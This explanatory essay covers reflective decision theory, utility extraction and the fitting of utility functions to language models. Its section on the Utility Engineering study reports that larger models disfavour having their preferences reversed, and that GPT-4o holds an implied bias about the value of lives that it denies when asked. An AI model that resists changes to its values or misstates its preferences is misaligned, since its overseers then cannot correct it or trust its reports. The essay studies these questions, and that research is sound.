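# Reflective decision theory: deriving an agent's ideal successor from its type and traits

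## What the theory was meant to do and where the idea came from

Reflective decision theory is the study of agents that can make decisions about their own decision-making. Ordinary decision theory takes an agent's beliefs and preferences as fixed and works out which act it ought to choose. A program that can edit its own code can also choose to change its beliefs, its preferences, or the rule that turns the two into a choice. Around 2010, writers close to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped for a more ambitious theory under the same name. It would establish whether, given a complete description of a decision-making system, there is a fact about which improved system it should become.

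The standard behind that "should" has to come from the system itself. If a chess program's code ranks positions by the chance of winning, fixing a bug in its search improves the program by that standard, while turning it into a draughts program replaces it. The distinction is harder to draw with people. A smoker who loses the craving has probably become more like the person she wanted to be. It is much less clear that a miser who takes a pill that makes him generous has improved by any standard he held before taking it.

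These writers wanted a theory that would help them build an AI with humane values. Nobody could write those values down, and human beings were the obvious place to look for them. If a general theory could take a description of a human decision-maker and derive the decision-maker that humans ought to become by human standards, the AI could adopt the result.

### The terms, with one example

An agent is anything that selects among acts according to how things stand. A program that routes parcels will do: each morning it picks the motorway or the back road. An outcome is a way things may turn out, such as the parcel arriving late. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how strongly the agent prefers it; suppose the program assigns 10 to arrival on time, 4 to late arrival and 0 to loss. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability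 of each outcome given the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Suppose a parcel sent by the motorway has a 70% chance of arriving on time, a 20% chance of arriving late and a 10% chance of being lost. The expected utility of the motorway is then 7 + 0.8 + 0 = 7.8. On the back road, no parcels are lost but half arrive late, so the expected utility is 5 + 2 = 7, and the program takes the motorway.

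A second program is identical except that it assigns −10 to a lost parcel. Its expected utility is 6.8 for the motorway and still 7 for the back road, so it sends the parcel by the back road. The two programs share an agent type, which is the general form of an agent's decision-making. Here the type is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". They differ in a trait, which is a feature that can vary between agents of the same type. Here the trait is the utility function. A third program, which repeats yesterday's road unless yesterday's parcel came late, belongs to another type. It has no utility function, but it does have traits, such as how many minutes count as late.

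A successor is the agent that results when an agent rewrites itself or builds a replacement. One possible successor of the second program has more accurate traffic figures but is otherwise the same. Another is the same program with its −10 changed to 0. The first change can only help, judged by the program's existing numbers. The second change sends the parcel down the motorway, a choice the original program scores at 6.8, compared with 7 for the alternative. So in this toy case there seems to be a fact about which successor is better, and it depends only on the program.

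The whole hope fits into a function with two steps. Write D for the description of a system, T for its type and θ for its traits:

- Extraction: E(D) = (T, θ), which says what kind of decision-maker the system is and what it values.
- Idealisation: I(T, θ) = (T\*, θ\*), which says what type and traits it ought to have instead.

The ideal successor is then I(E(D)). Extraction is trivial for the parcel program, since a programmer can read the numbers in the file. For a brain, it may be most of the work, because no one has found a table of utilities there. Idealisation looks easy in the toy case only because the type is so simple. For the third program, which repeats yesterday's road, the theory would have to settle whether it should become an expected-utility maximiser at all and, if so, with which numbers. The two steps can also fail separately. Extraction may return several pairs that fit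 the description equally well, and idealisation may return no successor or many.

### The narrow sense: an agent that edits itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, originally used the phrase more narrowly, for a decision theory that could cover an agent's changes to the part of itself that makes the changes. He told readers of the web forum LessWrong that such a theory was at the top of his list of basic theoretical work to do next. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short biographical note, describes the theory as a foundation for agents that keep stable preferences as they rewrite their own source code.

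In the parcel example, a fixed procedure compares two roads. A theory is needed when one of the options is to replace the procedure, because the value of that option depends on everything the replacement will go on to choose, including any further replacements it makes. The agent therefore needs grounds for trusting a successor that may well reason better than it does, and it has to find them with its current reasoning. Yudkowsky argued that existing theories run into difficulty here because of Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

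The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a list in circulation by April of that year, includes an entry subtitled "Extending Statistical Decision Theory to Strongly Self-Modifying Systems". There the institute complained that statistical decision theory has little to offer on software that regularly decides to alter its own code in radical ways. Two neighbouring entries are equally relevant. One is about the conditions under which a system's goals stay the same while it modifies itself, and adds that giving the system the top-level goal of keeping its goals would not guarantee this. The other calls for a mathematical version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. The institute wanted to know when a population's CEV would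 exist at all, and suspected that the answer depends on how far the members' beliefs diverge.

In 2011 the institute listed self-modification and the idealisation of human wishes as separate problems, and it used the name "reflective decision theory" only for self-modification.

Some people on LessWrong doubted that the item deserved its rank. One objection was that existing decision theory would already be enough to automate nearly every job if somebody knew how to implement it, so a group in a hurry to build machine intelligence would spend its time on implementation. That seems right, but Yudkowsky was worried about what such a machine would later turn itself into. Another participant had stopped worrying about self-modification because he now treated building an AI as a single choice of the program whose running has the best consequences, and he thought stable goals would follow from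 that choice. The reply was that this hides the difficulty, because someone still has to describe an algorithm that will handle self-modification and explain why it will.

The LessWrong wiki entry *Reflective Decision Theory*, begun by radical_negative_one, uses the term more loosely, for any decision theory that an agent would not regret having used. Its example is Newcomb's problem. A being that predicts choices very reliably sets out an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take just that box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box average $990,000, and players who take both average $11,000. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act can cause, still recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes.

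An agent that follows causal decision theory and can edit its code before the prediction has reason to make itself take one box. The entry therefore treats regret as a sign that agents able to modify themselves would abandon a decision theory, and it points to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory as a proposed solution. The case bears on the larger question because the agent should, by its own standards, change how it makes decisions while keeping the same utility function (more money is better).

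### The wide sense: Mitchell Porter's comments

Mitchell Porter gave the clearest statement of the larger theory in comments on LessWrong, where he later recalled pressing the point around 2010. In the first of two comments, he asked Yudkowsky whether it was worth trying to work out the "human utility function" directly, and described the existing plan as he understood it. A self-improving AI would be given a specimen of humanity and told to become an ideal moral agent, as that specimen implicitly defines one. The AI would need a way to work out the specimen's decision procedure and leave out what is inessential. It would then use "reflective decision theory" to extrapolate an ideal morality, relative to the species, from whatever in that procedure serves as a utility function. The plan also required "interim Friendliness", some assurance that the AI would do nothing terrible to people while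 it was still finding out what they valued.

Yudkowsky divided the work at much the same point. In discussing how to extend human morality to circumstances no human has met, he separated capturing a detailed picture of human psychology from the processes then applied to it, such as letting the people in the picture judge themselves or correcting their beliefs with the AI's better knowledge. Both he and Porter described the two steps, but only Porter called the second one reflective decision theory.

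His other comment replied to a thought experiment in which a villain learns that an AI is about to compute humanity's CEV with equal weight for everyone. The villain uploads his mind and makes a trillion slightly different copies of it, leaving the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight. Porter thought this mistook CEV for a poll. He pointed out that the "C" stands for "coherent" and said that the key step is to understand the architecture of human decision-making in the abstract. The AI must first find the right concepts, the human analogues of a utility function and of terminal values (things valued for their own sake). It must then complete and idealise the architecture using criteria that the architecture already contains, and only then apply the resulting procedure to the world and its actual inhabitants. On this reading, the trillion copies add nothing because they all share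 the same architecture.

He expected the output to be very abstract. People love food, sex and travel, but they can also think about how to treat beings that care for none of these, so "give every sentient being food" could not be a first principle. The principles would still have to imply that a hungry human should be fed. They would also have to depend on human nature. Humans, unlike rocks, agree that certain outcomes are bad, and the AI has to copy whatever makes that difference.

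This reply to the villain works against crude vote-counting, but it assumes that people share one architecture and that this architecture settles enough of what they value. If much of what people value lies in traits that differ from person to person, the AI still has to combine those traits somehow, and the problem of the villain can return at that stage. The AI would have a similar difficulty combining values even with a single person. Suppose it has narrowed the candidates to utility functions A and B, and thinks each is 50% likely to be the right one. Where they favour different acts, it cannot simply average them, because nothing yet fixes how many units of A equal one unit of B.

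Porter departed furthest from his contemporaries over who should do the work. CEV was for him basically an exercise in applied neuroscience, and neuroscientists were already studying the brain as a decision system. They might finish before any AI did, just as physicists worked out quantum electrodynamics without a machine's help. In that case nobody would need to hand the derivation of first principles to an AI. The human result could simply go into the machine, or serve as a check on it: give the AI some of the data and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. He was careful about the limits of this. Pure thought could not be trusted to get human values right, and pure neuroscience would deliver only a neutral causal account of the brain, with no guidance on how to use it. The researchers would have to avoid false moral assumptions that they held openly, and also those that shaped their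 work without their noticing. (One can imagine a laboratory that treats considered verbal judgement as the person's real opinion and appetite as noise. It has decided a great deal before the first scan.)

Porter also admitted that much of this was not in the published expositions of CEV, such as those by Yudkowsky, Mijic and Nesov. He said he had taken the philosophy and added that information about what people want to want must come from studying the brain. The wide sense of "reflective decision theory" is thus one commenter's reconstruction of a plan, not the institute's doctrine. The reconstruction is useful because it shows that the plan depends most on the "criteria already implicit" in the architecture. Porter did not say how to recognise such criteria, or what to do if a brain contains two sets of them that conflict.

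### The two steps as open problems

Complaints about the extraction step predate his comments. *SIAI CV critique*, a response to Yudkowsky's proposal by someone who preferred to base an AI's values on human expressions of happiness, objected that the proposal left unclear how a machine would recognise human volition. By 2012 the institute itself was describing the gap. Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined as an intern in April 2011 and soon led the institute, wrote two lists of open problems. The shorter, *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* (2012), lists both steps next to each other: construing utility functions from psychologically realistic models of human decision processes, and formalising the extrapolation of values. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that is reliably good for humanity.

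The longer and earlier list, Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World*, explains why each problem was open. Humans do not appear to have coherent utility functions. Muehlhauser cited the neurobiology of choice and experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people's choices violate the axioms of utility theory. Economists and computer scientists had methods for extracting utilities from behaviour, but these covered only narrow ranges of preference, such as those needed for a particular piece of decision-support software. One way around this was to let actual people reason about their preferences for a very long time, perhaps as uploads running at high speed, but research on uploading might produce a dangerous brain-like AI first.

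He was blunter about idealisation, saying that philosophers had worked on value extrapolation for a long time, that their main results showed that certain approaches fail, and that there was still no algorithm "that might plausibly work". Even so, Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) recommends theories on which value depends on what a person would prefer under ideal conditions as a promising basis for machine ethics.

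"Reflective decision theory" has a separate entry on the longer list, where it has the narrow sense of how an agent considering a radical change to its decision mechanism can make sure that its expected utility will not fall. Muehlhauser filed this under the architecture of safe AI and the two steps under its goals. He also included a rough ladder of agent types from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who expected systems to progress, as computing power grows, from stimulus and response through learning, reasoning and self-improvement to full rationality. Muehlhauser only asked whether this was true. If it were a law of development, it would settle part of what the idealiser has to determine, because every type would be heading for the same T\*. It would still leave open which utility function a system should have once it is fully rational.

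The institute may have had more than it published. Muehlhauser wrote in the shorter list that much of the technical agenda ought to stay secret, for the same reasons one might keep the DNA of a synthetic supervirus secret. Still, someone who had a good unpublished algorithm would be unlikely to write "no plausible algorithm".

### What became of it

Later agendas treated the two subjects separately. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein placed decision theory and "Vingean reflection" (the problem of reasoning about a successor more capable than oneself) under the design of reliable agents, and covered how to specify values in a separate chapter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) continues the self-modification half of the old programme. It treats an agent as a physical system that has to reason about its own parts, which it can modify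 and which may work against each other.

More than a decade after his early comments, Porter returned to the other half of the idea, deriving human-friendly values from neuroscience. He had once predicted that a research community would have a tentative draft of such values before anyone came close to human-level AI. He now called this a path not taken. Some proposals had left the hard work to uploaded humans. Newer ones, such as Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, left it to a superintelligent modeller that would find the relevant causal structure of the human mind. He thought both were attractive because they offered a method simple enough to specify once and then run. His own idea was closer to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people keep correcting the system, but it would have relied on scientists to extract the human decision procedure through ordinary research. He named one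 piece of work, by June Ku, that gives a specific method for getting from the inconsistent imperatives in an actual brain to an idealised rational utility function, and he thought it was badly underappreciated.

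## The expected-utility maximiser as a type, the utility function as its trait

Deriving an ideal successor looks most realistic when the agent is an expected-utility maximiser, because the improvements are easy to specify. Its beliefs can be made more accurate, or its search for acts more thorough, while its utility function stays the same. The type also has a precise mathematical characterisation, which gives the conditions an agent's preferences must satisfy if it belongs to the type.

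The expected-utility maximiser is the natural place to start, because a theory that cannot identify this type and its trait is unlikely to identify those of a brain. Some people doubt that the type deserves so much attention. *Why The Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that not every goal-directed system maximises expected utility and gives humans as the example, which is a good reason not to treat the maximiser as typical.

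### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can represent. Their agent compares lotteries, each of which yields certain outcomes with stated probabilities. Write A ≼ B if the agent finds B at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms:

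- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise is no better than one that yields B with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C and p are.

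The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique up to positive linear transformation, meaning that another function represents the same preferences if and only if it has the form a × u + b, where a is positive and b is any real number.

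Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and is indifferent between tea and a lottery with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water. If we assign coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0, the utility of tea must be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. These three utilities determine every other choice the agent makes among these drinks, including choices between lotteries. For example, a lottery with a 50% chance of tea, 30% of coffee and 20% of water has an expected utility of 0.35 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.65, so the agent would rather have tea for certain.

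The same result follows from the axioms without any utilities. Independence lets us replace the tea inside the lottery with the 70–30 gamble the agent finds equally good. This adds half of 70%, or 35 percentage points, to the chance of coffee, so the lottery is now a 65% chance of coffee and a 35% chance of water. The agent gives up tea only for at least a 70% chance of coffee, so it prefers tea to the lottery.

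This substitution is also the main idea of the proof. Continuity implies that, for each outcome between the best and the worst, the agent finds some gamble between those two equally good. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. Independence then allows any lottery to be replaced with an equally good gamble between the best and worst alone, in which the chance of the best equals the lottery's expected utility.

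The agent's utilities for coffee, tea and water could equally be 10, 7 and 0, or 15, 12 and 5. They could not be 10, 2 and 0, although the ranking is the same, because a coin toss between coffee and water has an expected utility of 5. The agent would prefer tea to the toss if tea's utility were 7, but the toss to tea if it were 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows how the same ranking can lead to different choices, using the example of a walker who may take an umbrella. Under one set of utilities, taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. Under another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4.

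An expected-utility maximiser's trait is the pattern in its utilities that survives rescaling, and the particular numbers in a file are one way of writing it down. The parcel program that assigns 10 to arrival on time, 4 to late arrival and −10 to loss has the same trait as the drinker, since adding 10 to each number and dividing by 20 gives the drinker's utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. The program is indifferent between a late parcel and a gamble with a 70% chance of arrival on time and a 30% chance of loss. The program that assigns 0 to loss has the pattern 1, 0.4 and 0, so it is indifferent when the chance of arrival on time is 40%. The two programs' traits differ only in this probability. The freedom to rescale is also why an AI that is unsure between two utility functions cannot simply average them.

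Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. A theory that starts from a bare description of a system must find the system's beliefs as well as its utilities, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences can reveal both. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the ranking satisfies his axioms, it determines a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point. This would be a perfect way to extract beliefs and utilities, but no agent's behaviour supplies the full ranking, which must cover every assignment of outcomes to states, including some that nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

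### Behaving like a maximiser and being built as one

Both theorems leave open what a preference is. Many economists equate preferring coffee with being disposed to choose it. Completeness is then easy to satisfy, because an agent that has to choose between two drinks will take one of them. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead regard a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and many of them deny that a rational agent must have a judgement about every pair of options.

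This disagreement leads to two readings of "expected-utility maximiser". On the "as if" reading, a system belongs to the type if its choices maximise expected utility for some utility function. A comment under the LessWrong post *AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes a utility function as a map that observers use to track an agent's behaviour. On the structural reading, the system must contain a model that predicts the results of acts, a utility function that scores those results, and a search that uses both to pick an act.

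The parcel program qualifies on both readings. Suppose its programmer runs it on every possible traffic report, saves the answers in a table and deletes everything else. The table gives every parcel the same route as before, so it is still a maximiser on the "as if" reading, but not on the structural one. This difference matters in practice if somebody discovers that the old traffic model was wrong. Correcting the model in the original program leads to better routes by the program's own numbers, but the table contains no model to correct and no numbers by which a new route would be better.

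### Every system maximises something

A worse problem with the "as if" reading is that it excludes no behaviour. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a construction that shows this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, and added that others had given it before him.

Let a history be the complete sequence of what a system observes and does. Let π be the system's policy, the rule that gives its next act after any partial history. Define:

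U(h) = 1 if every act in the history h is the act that π gives at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π produces only histories with utility 1, whatever its surroundings do. Its expected utility is therefore 1, the highest value available, so it maximises expected utility. (Shah awards the point at each moment instead of once for the whole history, which makes no difference here.) The proof does not use any fact about π. A rock's policy is to do nothing, so it maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it does nothing. The proof also covers a machine that tosses coins to decide what to do, if we count the tosses among its observations.

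This may seem to make the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem empty. Shah explains that most of the axioms concern lotteries, whereas someone who knows a system's policy in a deterministic world only sees it choose one history over others. The only remaining requirement is transitivity, which an observer can always satisfy by ranking the chosen history first.

The standard argument for transitivity does not help either. Suppose an agent swaps water for tea and tea for coffee, then pays a penny to swap the coffee for water. It has its original drink and one penny less, and it can keep losing pennies by repeating the cycle. That looks irrational if the agent cares only about drinks and money, but if it cares about whole histories, it may have got the history it wanted.

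He was criticising the argument that a very intelligent AI must pursue goals because it will be too consistent to exploit. In reply, Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restated the triviality point but rejected his conclusion. Such a force might come from training, since a process that rewards end results will tend to weed out agents that pay to trade in circles. But this is a fact about the training process, and it can't be derived from the theorem and a description of the finished system alone.

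For reflective decision theory, this is worse than a loss of content, because the theory cannot improve a system if the extraction step returns a function that fits every system. Under the trivial function, any successor that might ever act differently has an expected utility below 1, so every system is already its own ideal successor. It follows that the parcel program ought to keep its faulty traffic figures and the smoker ought to keep her craving. Another function that fits every system gives all histories the same number, which makes every successor ideal, including a heap of scrap.

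### Two remedies and their costs

One remedy is to restrict what a utility function may range over. If it may depend only on whether the parcel arrives on time, late or not at all, the trivial function is ruled out and a system can fail the test. The program that repeats yesterday's road fails because, on two days with identical prospects, it may take the motorway once and the back road once. Both choices can maximise expected utility only if the two roads have exactly equal expected utility.

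However, the restriction may exclude things an agent values. People care whether a trial was fair as well as whether the verdict was right, and enjoying a melody takes time. A function of the final state of the world cannot represent the value of either. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity by saying that if the context of a choice matters to the agent, the description of the option should include it. That is reasonable in each case, but allowing it without limit readmits the trivial utility function. Somebody has to decide how much context to include, and the system's description does not settle this, which is awkward for a theory that was supposed to find its standard in the system itself.

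Restricting the allowed utility functions is not enough to stop a rock from counting as an expected-utility maximiser. If doing nothing is the only act available to the rock, it maximises every utility function. We also have to require that the system could have done something else.

A softer version of the remedy allows every utility function but penalises complex ones. The LessWrong post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* applies this to a robot that only twitches. A program that describes the robot as maximising a utility function is longer than one that just generates the twitches, and it predicts them no better. The trivial function is also useless for prediction, since nobody can write it down without first knowing what the system will do. I think this diagnosis of the rock is right, but the penalty makes membership of the type a matter of degree, and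 it favours short utility functions even when an agent's real values are long and messy.

The other remedy is to adopt the structural reading. The rock then doesn't count as a maximiser, because it has no model, utility function or search. Neither does the table of saved routes, although a maximiser produced every entry. That verdict is acceptable, if a little odd. The larger problem is that we need a criterion for when a physical thing, such as a brain, contains a utility function. If a brain contains none, it falls outside the type, and we can't derive its successor by simply keeping the utility function and improving the rest.

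### The blue-minimising robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a machine that makes it difficult to choose between these remedies. The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward, sweeps the camera around, and fires wherever the blue component of the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say its purpose is to rid the world of blue objects.

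Then someone puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. Every time the robot enters the room, it fires at the hologram without damaging it and ignores the projector. Next, someone fits the robot's camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue. The robot does not resist the lens or correct for it, and from then on it shoots yellow things.

"Minimise blue" therefore describes the robot well in ordinary surroundings but badly in these. One could amend the goal to cover whatever the robot's current visual system registers as blue, with an exception for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. The comparison is apt, because an observer who kept adding exceptions until the goal fit everything the robot did would arrive at the trivial function. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had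 the goal of destroying blue things, it was the robot's builders, who perhaps wanted it to fight an enemy in blue uniforms.

Each description implies a different successor. If the robot's utility function is about blue objects, it should become a robot that destroys the projector and refuses the lens. If its utility function is the trivial one, it should stay as it is. If it has no utility function, the type does not determine a successor. An engineer would probably build the version that destroys projectors, but she would be relying on the builders' purposes, which are not part of the robot.

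Looking inside the robot helps less than one might expect. Alexander also imagines giving it a side module with human-level intelligence that cannot read the robot's code and learns about itself only by watching what the robot does. The module concludes that it is on a quest against blue. After the lens goes on, the module may be horrified at what the robot is doing, but the laser keeps firing. One commenter argued that what the robot "actually wants" does not matter, whereas humans have an extra faculty that can answer questions about what they want. Another replied by describing a robot that answers such a question thoughtfully, asks for a wiser version of itself to decide, and then goes back to shooting blue things. The reply shows that an answer is evidence about what a system values only if whatever produced the answer can also affect what the system does.

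In the same discussion, the decision theorist Wei Dai proposed a robot that behaves like the original but works differently inside. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and has a utility function that counts blue cells as bad. On the structural reading, this robot is an expected-utility maximiser and Alexander's is not, although their behaviour is indistinguishable. Dai's robot has what the simple recipe requires, a utility function to keep and a model to improve. But the world is not a grid of coloured cells, so a better model may contain no blue cells for the utility function to count.

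### Fitting utility functions to language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, make this a practical question. Someone can ask a model which of two things it prefers and get an answer, much as they might from the robot's side module. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers fit a utility function.

They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked it to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, with the outcomes in both orders. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, and the largest included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

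Because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

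This test avoids the triviality problem because the utility function may depend only on the outcomes. The function has 1,000 adjustable numbers, two for each of the 500 outcomes, and there are 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, so it could not fit the answers of a model that had no underlying order to them.

The larger models mostly passed these tests. Fitted utilities predicted their choices on unseen pairs more accurately than they predicted those of small models. Preference cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, and found that more capable models gave a lottery a utility closer to the expected utility of its prizes. This held even when the model had to infer the probabilities, as with the result of a future election.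 In those cases, the correlation between the size of the gap and the model's score on a general-knowledge test was about −0.68.

The researchers also trained simple linear readouts to predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity. In large models, the predicted utilities matched the model's choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it chooses.

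The closest thing to a test of action was a set of open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That rate is well short of a maximiser's, and the questions tested only stated choices in hypothetical situations.

The order in which the outcomes are presented can also change a model's choice. On close calls, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Taken at face value, this violates the assumption that preferences concern outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as the models' way of expressing indifference when the format does not allow it, and they average over the two orders. In support, they show that averaging makes the utilities fit much better. But averaging would also improve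 the fit if the models were simply biased towards one letter, because it cancels such a bias whatever the cause. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little across seven languages, under different wordings and labels, and after long stretches of unrelated software code.

If the fitted function is the model's trait, that trait includes some disturbing preferences. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Anyone extracting the trait would have to decide whether it is the exchange rate implied by thousands of small choices or the principle the model states, and how well the function fits those choices cannot determine which is right.

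When choosing between $1,000 now and other sums later, the larger models discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, which counts against a simple story in which models become expected-utility maximisers as they grow. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a delayed reward falls steeply at first and more gently afterwards. Suppose an agent divides each sum by one plus the delay in months. It prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, because it values the first at 100 and the second at 75. If both dates are a year later, it prefers the $150, which it values at about 10.7, to the $100, which it values at about 7.7. If it always discounts from the present moment, it will change its mind as the dates approach, so it has reason today to limit the choices it can make next year. The experiment offered only choices that began "now", so it did not show any reversals.

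Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rank futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models ranked these reversals lower when the original preference was strong. An expected-utility maximiser should do the same, because a successor with reversed preferences would choose badly by the maximiser's present utilities. The researchers add that this does not show that models actively resist changes to their values. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. After two passes through about 10,000 questions, its agreement with the assembly on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

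## Finding an agent and its goal in a physical or computational description

In 2010 Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, proposed treating preference extraction as a problem about computer programs. The agent would be software on an ordinary computer, and the analyst would try to derive its preference from its code without describing the physical world.

### Nesov's proposal

In this proposal, a strategy specifies what a program would output for every possible sequence of inputs. Nesov used the term "syntactic preference" for an ordering of strategies from worse to better. The more familiar semantic preference ranks ways the world might be. The parcel program's semantic preference ranks a parcel that arrives on time above a late one. Its syntactic preference would rank whole tables of responses that contain no reference to parcels, such as "motorway after report 1, back road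 after report 2".

He left the world out because anyone who states a preference about the world must say what it contains, and may get this wrong. Programs and strategies are mathematical objects that stay the same whatever physicists discover. An analyst can add the world back later by supplying model worlds and working out where each strategy would lead in them.

Wei Dai thought the idea worth exploring but saw two problems. One was that his preferences seemed to depend on what reality ultimately is. He was inclined to think that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, but he could not say what he preferred until he had settled what that meant. He asked what would happen if someone tried to extract his preferences before then. Nesov replied that an AI's designers should leave such questions to the AI. Dai might already know how he wanted to investigate the nature of reality,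 and that process would define his preference even before anyone had carried it out.

Definitions of this sort are legitimate. "The trillionth digit of π" picks out one digit even for someone who doesn't know which digit it is. But unlike the calculation of π, a person's inquiry into metaphysics may end differently depending on which book he reads first, in which case the analyst still has to choose between the possible inquiries.

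Dai's other problem was how to separate true preferences from the effects of limited computing power and faulty hardware. Suppose a chess player overlooks a mate in two. An analyst who assumes that she ranks her actual strategy highest will conclude that she wanted to overlook it. Nesov answered that human preferences are largely about consequences in the world, which includes the agent's own hardware, so an AI with those preferences would care how well its hardware was working. That may be true of an AI that already has the right preferences, but it does not help the analyst recognise mistakes made by the person whose preferences the AI is meant to have.

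Dai also asked how such an AI would make people better off, since it seemed likely to simulate exact copies of them, who would then build another AI, and so on. Nesov said that merely copying a human would be pointless and that he had never described a way to extract a preference. He had some ideas but thought them too vague to share. He was surer that extraction had to be automatic, because human values are too complex to write down by hand. Dai doubted this too. Someone with the full range of human values might still be willing to fill the universe with pure pleasure, even if that meant giving up every other value, and could build an AI with that single goal.

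### Programs and the functions they compute

It matters whether the analyst studies a program or the function it computes. The function is the strategy, a map from inputs to outputs, and different programs can compute the same one. Nesov thought that a preference, once defined, only has to rank strategies, but he strongly suspected that defining it requires looking at how the agent works inside. For example, a chess program that runs out of time before it finds the mate may play the same move as a program designed to lose, but only the first program's code contains a search for a win.

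The question also arose for utility, and in a related discussion Nesov suggested that a preference could be a fixed program that takes no input and computes a utility. For Newcomb's problem, this program might contain two copies of the player's code. It runs one copy to predict the choice, which determines what is in the closed box, runs the other to make the choice, and adds up the money. A player that knows its own code and can prove that both copies are equivalent to it can work out how much money each choice would yield.

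A program without inputs computes only a constant, which is a problem for one commenter's objection that a function might capture preference better than a program. If the player takes one box, the constant is 1,000,000, and a program that just prints "1,000,000" computes the same function. That program would be useless to the player, who has to reason about how the total depends on the choice.

### Which program a physical system runs

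Nesov's analyst starts with code, but someone who starts with a brain must first establish which program it runs. Two philosophers have argued that such questions have no useful answer because any physical system can be said to run any program.

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that a physical system can be described as running any program with finitely many states and no inputs, provided that the system does not return to an earlier state. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B, while a rock warms up in the sun, so that its physical state is different every minute. If "A" means the rock's state at 9:00 or 9:02, and "B" means its state at 9:01 or 9:03, then the rock goes through A, B, A and B, as the program requires. John Searle similarly claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that some pattern in the movements of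 the molecules in the wall behind him has the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program.

If they are right, extraction fails before anyone tries to fit a utility function. A wall would run both the parcel program that assigns 0 to a lost parcel and the one that assigns −10, so it would have both traits.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels fit what the rock actually did, but a program also determines what would have happened if the system had been in another state. If the rock had been colder at 9:01, the labels would not specify what came next. Chalmers therefore required the physical system to have the right counterfactual behaviour, meaning the right transitions from every state the program could be in.

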